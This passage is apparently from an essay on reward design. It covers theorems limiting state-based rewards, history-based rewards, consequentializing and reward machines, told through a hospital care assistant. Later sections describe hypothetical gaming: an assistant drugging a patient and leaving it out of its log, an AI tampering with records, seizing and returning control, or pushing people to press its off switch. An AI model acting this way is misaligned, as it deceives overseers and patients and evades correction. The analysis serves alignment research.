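So far the assistant has always known which statements are lies. Absolute prohibitions become much less attractive when it does not. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise this problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their main case, which *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) revisits, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we do not know whether he is doing it on purpose. A rule against intentionally killing the innocent does not specify how sure of his guilt we need to be before we shoot.

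Huemer (2010) considers three answers in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Suppose the hospital forbids the assistant to deceive the patient, and each simplified answer about her treatment has some chance of deceiving her.

- If the ban applies whenever the chance is above zero, the assistant can say almost nothing.
- If it applies only when deception is certain, it almost never applies.
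- If it applies above a threshold, such as 5%, two answers that each carry an independent 4% risk are both allowed. Together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so giving both is forbidden.

Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Courts that required absolute certainty of guilt would never punish anyone, while courts that accept less will almost certainly punish some innocent people over time.

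A finite penalty avoids these problems. If the penalty for deceiving the patient is 50, an answer with a 4% risk of deceiving her has an expected penalty of 2, and two such answers have an expected penalty of 4. The assistant gives each answer that is worth more than 2 to her, and it reaches the same decisions whether it judges the answers separately or together. This also makes the failure to express a strict priority look less serious, since a strict priority ranks an idle assistant above a diligent one with a one-in-a-billion chance of lying, which few patients would want.

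A defender of absolute bans could reply that the ban should cover only intentional deception, because agents know their own intentions. Huemer, following Jackson and Smith, doubts that people can be completely certain even of their own intentions. He considers limiting the ban to conscious intentions, but agents can still be uncertain about other facts. In the skier's case, for instance, we know that we intend to shoot him but not whether he is innocent.

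A finite penalty can also fit the more moderate view, which Hammerton mentions, that a constraint may be broken to prevent enough harm. A penalty of 25 deters the lie about the tablets, however long the course, because that lie never gains more than 18. The same penalty permits a lie that would prevent a harm worth 1,000. For many objections to lying, such a penalty may be closer to what people want than an absolute ban. The scheduled messages are an exception, because no uniform penalty, however large, will make the assistant refuse to lie to the technician.

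## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

In 2021, Abel and colleagues proved that state-based rewards cannot express some quite simple preferences. Later work identified the assumption about preferences that such rewards require. How much these results matter for objections to process depends largely on what the state records. State-based rewards are limited when the state leaves out an earlier event that matters to the objection. Even when the state shows which statements are lies, a fixed penalty cannot express a strict ban on lying.

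### Three ways to state a preference

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. They consider three ways in which Alice might state her wishes for a given environment:

- A set of acceptable policies divides all policies into good ones and bad ones. Each policy is a fixed choice of action for every state.
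- A policy order ranks policies, possibly with ties, and may leave some of them unranked.
- A trajectory order ranks runs of a fixed length, so Alice can say that reaching the goal safely is best and that reaching a halfway point quickly is second best.

A reward can express a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, which Abel and colleagues call "equal", all acceptable policies have the same return and every other policy has a lower one. In the loose sense, which they call "range", acceptable policies may have different returns, but each must have a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

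The main theorem is that, in some environments, state-based rewards cannot express some preferences of each kind. The proof uses an XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which the agent should take a certain action in exactly one of two states. Keeping promises has the same pattern.

### A promise to wake the patient

Suppose the care assistant can promise in the evening to wake the patient at six, or make no promise. At six, it can wake her or let her sleep. She wants it to wake her if it promised to, and otherwise to let her sleep. The state at six records the time and that she is asleep, but not the promise.

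The return of each plan is the reward for the evening's choice plus the discounted reward for the morning's choice:

V(promise, wake) = R(promise) + γ·R(wake)

V(no promise, sleep) = R(no promise) + γ·R(sleep)

V(promise, sleep) = R(promise) + γ·R(sleep)

V(no promise, wake) = R(no promise) + γ·R(wake)

The patient likes the first two plans and objects to the last two. But the first two returns add up to the same four terms as the last two:

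V(promise, wake) + V(no promise, sleep) = V(promise, sleep) + V(no promise, wake)

If both good plans beat both bad plans, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal for every γ, so no state-based reward can express her preference, even under the looser standard. Each plan here leads to exactly one course of events, so the same argument covers all three ways of stating the preference.

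The proof also works if she judges only that waking her is better after a promise and that letting her sleep is better without one. Adding the two corresponding inequalities contradicts the equation. For the same reason, a state-based reward function can't express her objection to the lie about the sedative.

A more easygoing patient might object only to the broken promise and not mind an early waking that she never asked for. Three of the four plans are then acceptable. The strict standard is still out of reach. If the three acceptable plans all have the return v, the equation gives the broken promise a return of v + v − v = v as well. But a designer can meet the looser standard by paying 1 for making no promise, 1 for waking her and 0 for anything else. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

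| | Wakes her at six | Lets her sleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised to wake her | 0.9 | 0 |
| Made no promise | 1.9 | 1 |

The broken promise ranks last, as it should, but the reward achieves this by favoring avoiding promises and waking the patient, neither of which she asked for. Every reward that meets the looser standard must do the same. To rank the broken promise below the kept one, it must value waking her more than letting her sleep. To rank the broken promise below making no promise and letting her sleep, it must value making no promise more than making one. The top policy under any such reward is therefore to promise nothing and wake her anyway. She said she accepts this, so the reward is correct by the looser standard, but if she even slightly prefers sleeping in, the assistant will learn the wrong habit.

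### Which sets of policies fail

Abel and colleagues also derive a condition that explains failures in larger environments. If a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, it must be possible to get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set on the way. This is because some single change improves any policy that is not yet optimal. A series of such changes leads from each acceptable policy to an optimal one, and an improved version of an acceptable policy cannot be unacceptable. (If several policies are optimal, single changes connect those too.)

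The grid agent that must always move in the same direction fails this condition. Switching it from "always left" to "always up" one cell at a time first produces a policy that moves up in one cell and left in all the others. A hospital that will accept waking both wards at six or both at seven also fails, because changing one ward's time first means waking the two at different times. In the promise example, changing either choice alone produces a broken promise or an unwanted waking.

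In its summary of the work, DeepMind (2021) gives another example, in which an agent should go all the way around a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on whether the agent was already going clockwise, which can't be determined from its position.

Other failures remain even when the reward can depend on the whole history. Suppose two assistants behave identically except that one would lie if the patient asked about her tablets, and neither ever lets the conversation get that far. She may well prefer the honest one, but the two policies lead to the same events, so they have the same return under any reward. Abel and colleagues include an example of this kind. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by defining preferences between policies in terms of the histories that the policies produce.

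### Checking whether a reward exists

For a small environment, a designer can compute whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues first calculate the expected frequency with which each relevant policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If ρ(s, a) is that frequency, the policy's return is the sum of ρ(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions. Each preference between two policies then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest margin ε.

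In the promise example, two of the inequalities are V(promise, wake) ≥ V(promise, sleep) + ε and V(no promise, sleep) ≥ V(no promise, wake) + ε. Adding them and cancelling gives 0 ≥ 2ε. The margin ε therefore cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, which differ from them in a single state. An environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours. The computation takes time polynomial in the length of the designer's statement, which usually makes it feasible, but a complete ranking can be very long. With ten states and three actions, it would have to cover 59,049 policies. The designer also needs to know the environment's transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a hospital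 ward. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If the designer may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward that fits a policy order is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

The algorithm can handle several environments with the same states and actions by combining their inequalities. But even when each environment has a reward that expresses a given preference, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend only on the state. In their example, the agent is randomly placed in one of two states, and it should take action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 leaves the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the other environment, the effects are reversed. The correct policy therefore leads to the first state in one environment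 and the second state in the other, so no state-only reward can favour it in both. A reward that also depends on actions solves this example by giving the correct action in each state a higher value.

Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, and lying provides one. Suppose that tomorrow the assistant will talk to one of two patients, Carla or Dana, and can be honest or lie to whichever it meets. The hospital ranks a policy of honesty towards both patients first and a policy of lying to both last. The two policies of lying to only one patient tie in between. If the assistant is equally likely to meet either patient, equal penalties for the two lies produce this ranking. If it is nine times as likely to meet Carla, the penalty for lying to Dana must be nine times the penalty for lying to Carla to preserve the tie, so no single reward works in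 both situations. The hospital objects to the assistant being disposed to lie to a patient, however likely they are to meet, but the expected return weights the penalty for each lie by its probability.

Abel and colleagues also ran an experiment to measure how common inexpressible preferences are. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies.

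Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting. More sets passed the looser standard than the strict one. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger, and it fell most as the policies in a set became more different from one another. We would expect this if acceptable policies have to be connected by single changes. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. More basically, they drew the sets at random, whereas people have reasons for accepting some policies and rejecting others. The experiment therefore suggests that inexpressible preferences are not rare, but it does not show how many real objections are among them.

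### A shared past cannot reverse a ranking

The examples so far leave open exactly which preferences a state-based reward can express. Bowling and colleagues answer this for preferences over histories and over lotteries, which are chances of getting one history or another. They prove that a state-based reward expresses such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. They also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

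- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a mixture of A with some third lottery C is better than the same mixture of B with C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

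Some of the preferences that a penalty failed to express violate these axioms. For example, a strict priority of honesty over help violates continuity. Continuity requires some mixture of honest diligence and lying to be exactly as good as honest idleness, but under this priority any chance of a lie makes the mixture worse.

A limit on average deception can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained problems in general. Suppose a hospital lets the assistant use the secret sedative on at most half of all nights and, within that limit, wants the patient to be as rested as possible. Drugging her every night breaks the limit, so leaving her awake every night is better. But if the assistant uses each option on only half of the nights and talks to her on the other half, both mixtures meet the limit. The one with the sedative leaves her better rested, so the ranking reverses.

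A preference that satisfies the four axioms assigns a utility to every history, which is all that a history-based reward needs. State-based rewards also require a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, such as an observation and an action, and let A and B be two possible futures. Write t·A for the step t followed by A. The axiom requires that, for every t, A and B, the person is indifferent (~) between two lotteries:

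[1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·A

The fractions are probabilities, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. The axiom is easiest to read when γ(t) = 1, which makes each lottery a coin flip. The first gives either t followed by A, or B alone. The second gives either t followed by B, or A alone. In both lotteries, t, A and B each occur with probability 1/2, so the person is indifferent only if it does not matter to them whether t is followed by A or by B.

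Discounted returns satisfy the axiom. If u is the return, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A), and likewise for B. Multiplying the utility of each lottery by 1 + γ(t) gives

left side: r(t) + γ(t)·u(A) + γ(t)·u(B)

right side: r(t) + γ(t)·u(B) + γ(t)·u(A)

These are equal. The axiom also has a consequence for process objections. In terms of utilities, it implies that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

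Putting the same step t before futures A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), which is never negative. Their ranking therefore stays the same if γ(t) is positive, and the person is indifferent between them if γ(t) = 0. Applying the equation repeatedly extends this to a past of any length, so a shared past can make two futures equal in value but cannot otherwise change their ranking.

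Many process objections break this rule. Let A be a morning on which the assistant sits down with the patient and goes through the record of the night, and let B be a morning on which it simply serves breakfast. If it secretly drugged her, she wants the disclosure. If it only talked with her, a solemn review of the record would worry her for no reason, and carrying on is better. In symbols:

u(sedative·A) > u(sedative·B), which requires u(A) > u(B)

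u(talk·B) > u(talk·A), which requires u(B) > u(A)

The two conditions cannot both hold, whatever discount factors the designer assigns to talking and to the sedative. Apologies, warnings and corrections have the same structure, because they are appropriate after some histories and pointless or alarming after others.

### How much of the past can matter

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds increasingly strong assumptions to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and works out the form of the utility in each case. These results make it possible to place different objections on a scale.

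The strongest assumption is path-obliviousness, under which any two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good. Utility is then the difference between a number for the final state and a number for the starting state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as a task in which only the result matters, and gymnastics as one in which the whole performance matters. A person with path-oblivious preferences has no process objections, provided that the final state records nothing about how it came about.

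Additivity is weaker and allows each step to earn or cost something, with the utility of a trajectory being the sum. Memorylessness is weaker still. It requires only that a shared past should not change the ranking of futures. The utility then has the form u(t·A) = r(t) + m(t)·u(A), where m(t) is a positive multiplier that can differ from step to step. (Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom generalises both additivity and memorylessness.)

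| Assumption | Utility of a trajectory | An objection it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path-obliviousness | Final state's value minus starting state's value | None to the process |
| Additivity | Sum of a reward for each step | "You put something in my tea" |
| Memorylessness | Reward for the step, plus a multiple of the utility of what follows | "After that lie, your kindness is worth half as much to me" |
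| The four axioms alone | Any number for each whole trajectory | "You should have told me, given what you did" |

The objection in the third row reduces the value of what follows by a proportion, whereas an ordinary penalty subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose a good day is worth 10 after an honest evening and 5 after a lie. Subtracting 5 for the lie gives the right total only if a good day is certain to follow, but halving the value of the next day gives the right total whether or not it is good. State-based rewards with a fixed discount factor cannot express this halving, but the more general form, in which the discount depends on the step, can.

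Pitis (2019) had already argued for such variable discounts in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of Pitis's examples, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Some reasonable-looking values for the routes are inconsistent with every fixed discount factor. Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, some state-based reward gives the best policy and its exact value but may rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. That reward is therefore reliable only for an agent that becomes optimal.

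Pitis's framework rules out the patient's demand for disclosure by explicitly assuming that preferences do not depend on the time or on what happened before. One reason Pitis gives is that typical reinforcement learning agents already work under this restriction. That is a good reason for building a tractable theory, but it is little evidence of what people want. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a more substantial reason. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, they consider it reasonable to assume that it also contains everything needed to compare possible futures.

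The patient would probably disagree. Even if the assistant's promise to wake her doesn't change what will happen if it lets her sleep, the promise may still affect whether it should. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter could reply that there is no longer any reason to keep the promise if it changes nothing from now on. The theorems cannot settle that dispute. Transitivity and independence are widely regarded as requirements of rationality, although independence is controversial. Temporal γ-indifference is much harder to defend as one, since a person can consistently want an apology after an injury and not otherwise.

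Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if preferences are memoryless and the value of every policy exists, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Under such preferences, an assistant that remembers its promise can therefore do just as well by ignoring it.

### What the theorems depend on

Each of these results holds for a given description of the state. If the state at six recorded whether the assistant had promised, the reward function could distinguish letting the patient sleep after a promise from letting her sleep without one. The four terms would no longer cancel, and a penalty for letting her sleep after a promise would express her objection. Abel and colleagues say they take the states as given because allowing rewards to depend on history raises the question of whether the states should change too. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on what the designer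 observes, which may be more than the agent observes. Their theorem then applies to the designer's observations, so a designer who can see the promise in the current observation can penalise breaking it.

So it matters how often a reasonable state description omits the relevant past. The patient normally remembers a promise, and her memory affects how she will react when she wakes up at eight. A state that predicts her reaction has to include that memory, and therefore the promise. The theorem applies most clearly when nothing in the present still depends on the past event, as with a promise to someone who has since died, or a sedative that has left the blood of a patient who never learned about it. It also applies when the designer uses a simplified state that leaves out people's memories, which is probably more common in practice.

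None of the theorems depends on deception, consent or manipulation. "Promise" and "wake" are names for actions, and the proof is the same under any other names. Someone who wants exactly one cup of coffee a day, in the morning or in the afternoon, has a preference that no state-based reward can express if the afternoon state does not record the morning's cup. Yet a state-based reward can easily penalise secretly dosing someone's tea, which is far more serious. An inexpressible preference is therefore not always a process objection, and even serious process objections can sometimes be expressed.

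The main theorem, as originally stated, establishes only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no state-based reward expresses. Abel and Ho overstate this in an informal restatement, writing that every finite environment has such a set. The stronger version is false, since in an environment with one state and two actions, a designer can make either action best or make them equally good, and there are no other cases.

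The theorems also assume that preferences are known, complete and unchanging. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing down a state-based reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate. They especially doubt completeness, because some values may not be comparable. A patient may be unable to say whether a good night with a lie is better or worse than a bad night without one, which is different from being indifferent, but a reward function still has to give each night a number.

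Abel and Ho describe rewards as one of several languages for goals, each with its own advantages. They list constraints, priorities and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about sequences of events) as more expressive than state-based rewards. The main advantage of state-based rewards is that they allow dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can come next. This works because the value of what follows a state does not depend on how the agent reached that state. The same property prevents a state-based reward from favouring disclosure only after a deception.

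## Does putting the past into the state solve the problem?

Once the state records the promise, a state-based reward can express the patient's wish about the six o'clock waking. Adding every past event to the state might likewise let the reward capture every objection to how an outcome was reached.

### Turning a utility over histories into a reward

Let hₜ be the history up to step t, meaning every state and action so far, and redefine the state as hₜ. This is a proper Markov state, because the history and the next action together fix the probability of each possible next history. Suppose the patient's preferences give a utility U to every complete history of n steps. The designer assigns any numbers at all to unfinished histories and sets the reward for each step to the change in utility:

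R(hₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = U(hₜ₊₁) − U(hₜ)

This is the recipe of Bowling and colleagues, but it now counts as a state-based reward because hₜ and hₜ₊₁ are states. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

[U(h₁) − U(h₀)] + [U(h₂) − U(h₁)] + … + [U(hₙ) − U(hₙ₋₁)] = U(hₙ) − U(h₀)

Every middle term is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the utility of the complete history minus U(h₀). The agent cannot affect U(h₀), so the expected return ranks policies exactly as the expected utility of the complete history does. The numbers for unfinished histories don't change this ranking, but they can still affect how fast the agent learns, since setting them all to 0 delays the whole reward until the last step.

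Discounting breaks the cancellation because later changes count for less. The designer can undo this by dividing each reward by γᵗ, which is allowed because the history shows how many steps have passed. But the rewards then grow quickly. With γ = 0.9, the division multiplies a reward by about 194 after 50 steps and about 37,600 after 100.

Another option is to use γU(hₜ₊₁) − U(hₜ) as the reward. The discounted sum is then γⁿU(hₙ) − U(h₀), which gives the right ranking if every history has the same length. If one history ends after three steps and another after ten, then with γ = 0.9 their utilities count for 73% and 35% of their full values, so the ranking may change.

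The method handles the lie about the sedative. Suppose waking rested adds 10 to a history's utility and the secret dose subtracts 4. The answer "you needed no medicine" adds 1 if it is true and subtracts 5 if it is false.

| History | Utility before the morning | Utility after the morning | Morning reward, no discounting | Morning reward, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talks, then gives the answer | 0 | 11 | 11 | 13.58 |
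| Talks, then stays silent | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12.35 |
| Sedates, then gives the answer | −4 | 1 | 5 | 6.17 |
| Sedates, then stays silent | −4 | 6 | 10 | 12.35 |

The last column is the morning reward divided by 0.81, so that discounting it gives the value in the previous column. The answer raises the undiscounted reward from 10 to 11 after talking and lowers it from 10 to 5 after the sedative. No reward could differ in this way when the morning state was the same in both cases.

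The patient's wish for disclosure only after a sedative stops being a problem for the same reason. The wish broke the rule that different pasts leading to the same state must leave the ranking of the same two futures unchanged. When the state includes the whole past, different pasts never lead to the same state, so the rule never applies.

This is a strong case that putting the past into the state solves the problem, as long as the preference can be written as an expected utility over histories. Adding the past does not help with a strict priority of honesty over help or a limit on the probability of deception, because neither can be written that way.

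### The same move in ethics

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar move in a 1997 article about choice. He distinguished culmination outcomes, which are the final results alone, from comprehensive outcomes, which include how the results came about and who chose them. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she will not rush to take it herself, even though she would end up in the same chair either way. Sen argued that her behaviour can still maximise something if the outcomes include the act of choosing.

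Moral philosophers use the same idea to defend consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. They "consequentialize" a rival theory by finding a ranking of outcomes under which the same acts are right on both theories. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant in the rival theory and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the fact that someone has broken a promise becomes a bad consequence.

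The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. It also describes philosophers' different reasons for doing this. Douglas Portmore wants to keep what he finds compelling in consequentialism while avoiding the verdicts that make utilitarianism hard to accept. Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to non-consequentialist views when the facts are uncertain.

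A reward designer is in much the same position as Lazar, since an agent needs the right ranking even if the explanation behind it is wrong. A common complaint about consequentializing is that it gets the explanation wrong, because what is wrong with breaking a promise to someone is not that the world then contains a broken promise. This matters less for a reward function than for a moral theory, but it still matters somewhat, because the agent will meet cases the designer never ranked, and we need the reason behind a verdict to know how to extend it to them.

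Brown argues that consequentialism is not an empty claim, because some moral theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. He proves that a theory fits consequentialism, as he defines it, only if it meets three conditions.

Agent neutrality requires that the same choices be right for all agents who have the same options. Nozick's side constraints conflict with this requirement because they give each agent a separate duty not to violate rights. Howard replies in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a consequentialist can accept such constraints without making value relative to the agent. Reward designers can ignore this dispute because they can penalize the assistant's own lies and no one else's.

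Brown also requires that every situation contain at least one right option. A theory that forbids all lies fails this requirement in the case of the scheduled messages. A reward function must still rank some option first, and it cannot also mark that option as wrong. A reward function that depends on history can at least favour an apology afterwards.

The remaining condition, dominance, is the most relevant to objections about process. If x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y must never be right when x is available. Brown's counterexample is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead of 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right,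 so no fixed ranking of the options can give both verdicts.

Many complaints about process depend on the alternatives in this way, as the Zurich students' ratings of the 8/2 split did. A designer could include the available options in the history, so that "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when it wasn't" become different outcomes with different utilities. Brown's argument assumes that the same outcome can occur in different situations, and he acknowledges that limiting which situations count may give the consequentialist another way to avoid his conclusion. But if no outcome occurs in more than one situation, a ranking that fits one situation doesn't constrain the ranking in the next.

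### Counting the histories

Suppose the assistant chooses one of three actions every hour and then finds the patient in one of four conditions. Each hour multiplies the number of possible histories by 3 × 4 = 12:

| Hours | Possible histories |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 144 |
| 5 | 248,832 |
| 10 | about 62 billion |
| 24 | about 8 × 10²⁵ |

A full state-based reward for the same ward needs only 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 numbers, however long the assistant works. Rating every possible ten-hour history, at one per second, would take the patient almost 2,000 years. Even if the assistant's actions completely determined her condition, there would still be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-hour histories and about 282 billion 24-hour histories.

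Learning also gets harder. When the state is the whole history, the agent never returns to a state within an episode and seldom reaches the same one in two episodes. It therefore has to estimate how similar different histories are, typically with a neural network.

Capturing most objections does not require the whole history. For the lie about the sedative, it is enough to add one bit to the state, recording whether the assistant drugged the patient that night. This turns four states into eight, and the reward into a table of at most 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 numbers. Reward machines offer a systematic way to build such finite summaries. But a designer who uses a summary has to know in advance which events people will object to, which keeping the whole history was meant to avoid.

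More detail can also expose disagreements among the people who teach a reward learner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to a prompt. In pooled judgements, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each result requires a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences would have to add up to 3 log 2, but differences around a loop always add up to zero. A cruder description that cannot distinguish the first response from the third hides the loop, but then those two must have equal rewards, which is also wrong.

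In experiments with synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail. More detail cannot worsen the best possible fit, because a reward need not depend on the extra detail. The finding therefore probably reflects which rewards training finds, or the limits Dong and colleagues place on the rewards they consider.

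### Does a reward over histories rule anything out?

A reward over whole histories can represent any pattern of behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows this by constructing a utility function for any given policy. U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does an assistant that drugs every patient and denies it the next morning.

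When the state is the history, Skalse and Abate's method of making a chosen policy optimal gives much the same result as Shah's construction. Shah's construction therefore meets only the weakest standard for expressing a preference. It scores every other policy by how closely it copies the chosen one, regardless of how much anyone objects to it.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, extends the point to preferences over states. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about which city she is in, she has wasted $150. If she cares about whole trajectories, she may simply like round trips. But she doesn't return to quite the same state either, since she is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. If the state includes all of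 that, preferences over states can justify her trip as well. (Ngo later added a note saying that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.)

So the difference between caring about states and caring about histories depends on how much of the past the state leaves out. Ngo thinks people do care about trajectories, and gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. In any given year, there may be no trace of whether anyone read it in earlier years. He adds that almost everybody relies to some extent on duties and virtues to make decisions, and that these are easier to describe as concerns about trajectories.

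The triviality objection is a serious problem for a reward learner, which must infer the reward from behaviour. A designer who already knows which reward to write can ignore it, because a language that can state any goal can state the right one. Now suppose a learner observes a nurse who always tells patients what medicine they have had. If any reward over histories is allowed, one that fits her behaviour perfectly gives 1 for each thing she did and 0 for everything else. The learner cannot use that reward to infer what she would want in a history it has not yet seen.

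The usual reply is that the constraint comes from considering only simple or learnable rewards. Shah himself expects that a utility function that someone explicitly writes into a system must be fairly simple, and that simple ones usually lead to goal-directed behaviour. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) makes the related point that a utility function explains nothing about the twitching robot, because a program that uses one to predict the robot's behaviour is longer than a program that predicts it will twitch again. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) also grants that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that pressures still push agents towards coherence.

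In the hospital example, an arbitrary reward that only sorts ten-hour histories into good and bad takes 62 billion bits, or about 8 gigabytes, to write down, while a rule against false answers about medication takes one sentence. A preference for short descriptions would therefore strongly favour the rule. But the rule is short only in a language that already has a word for a false answer. If a learner has to define falsehood in terms of sounds and chart entries, a reward that leaves out honesty may be simpler.

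### Future states and everything else

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) separates preferences over future states from other preferences. Someone with a preference over future states chooses between plans by what the world will be like after each plan is complete, typically long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. In one example, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and goes round in circles. This is foolish if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, since the swaps entertain him for little money.

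A state-based reward can concern what happens on the way, as a reward of −4 for dosing the tea does. Only a reward for the final state alone is clearly a preference over future states. The distinction between preferences over future states and preferences about what happens on the way therefore does not separate state-based rewards from history-based ones.

Byrnes draws the distinction because he wants an AI that people can switch off or correct. Unlike "the humans will remain in control", the goal "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" is about future states, so an AI could achieve it by taking control away and giving it back much later. He proposes that an AI score each plan both for its results and for how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. The patient could draw the same contrast. If an assistant lies to her at breakfast and confesses at supper, she ends up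 knowing the truth, but she has still been deceived.

Several commenters objected. One pointed out that states contain records, so if a logbook lists every event as it happens, a preference about the past can be expressed as a preference about the book's future contents. Byrnes replied that if the AI can tamper with the book, it will. If nobody can, the AI in effect has a preference over histories, and the book is only an implementation detail. That seems right, but most real records lie somewhere between these extremes.

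Another commenter noted that earlier mathematical work on AI systems that accept correction had already defined rewards and utilities over histories. Byrnes conceded this, which suggests that leaving out the past was not the only obstacle. Another objection was that the hard part is specifying what accepting correction means, whether or not that concerns future states, because a capable planner may learn to fool whatever detects it. Byrnes answered that someone who truly wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it. But he agreed that two people with that goal could disagree about strange cases, such as moving the whole forest to another planet, and he regards such cases as an open problem.

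### What the record leaves out

In the mathematics, the history is accurate by definition, but a real assistant has only what its sensors and the hospital staff have recorded. Suppose the assistant keeps its own log, and the reward depends on the log. A night with the sedative and a silent morning is worth 6 if the log mentions the drug and 10 if it does not. With the drug missing from the log, "you needed no medicine" also counts as a true answer, which brings the total to 11, the same as a night of talking followed by an honest answer. If talking takes any effort, the assistant does better by drugging her and leaving it out of the log.

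If the basic laws of physics are reversible, as they appear to be, the present state of the universe determines everything that came before. Ngo and Byrnes both consider this argument and set it aside. Byrnes points out that it would turn a simple preference for telling the truth now into an unfathomably complicated preference about the future arrangement of atoms. Logs, blood tests and people's memories are more usable traces of the past, but a process that people object to may alter any of them, including the memory of the person who would object.

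Even a perfect record contains only what happened. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that people who want an off switch want more than a history in which they press it and the AI stops. They want the AI to stop because they pressed it, and to stop whenever they press it. An AI that scores well only if someone presses the switch and it then stops has a reason to get people to press the switch.

A utility function over histories also cannot distinguish the two assistants that behave identically, even though one would have lied if the patient had asked about her tablets. Including their programs in the history would reveal this difference only to someone who worked out what each program would have done if she had asked.

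## What can a reward machine remember?

One extra bit in the state, recording whether the assistant had drugged the patient, was enough to separate a true answer from a lie. A reward machine extends this idea from one bit to any fixed amount of memory. It is a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states that moves between them as events occur, and it pays a reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the standard definition, refining one they had proposed in 2018. A simple reward machine has five parts:

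- U, a finite set of memory states;
- u₀, the memory state in which it starts;
- F, a set of final states in which it stops;
- δᵤ(u, σ), a transition function that gives the next memory state, where u is the current one and σ is the set of events that have just occurred;
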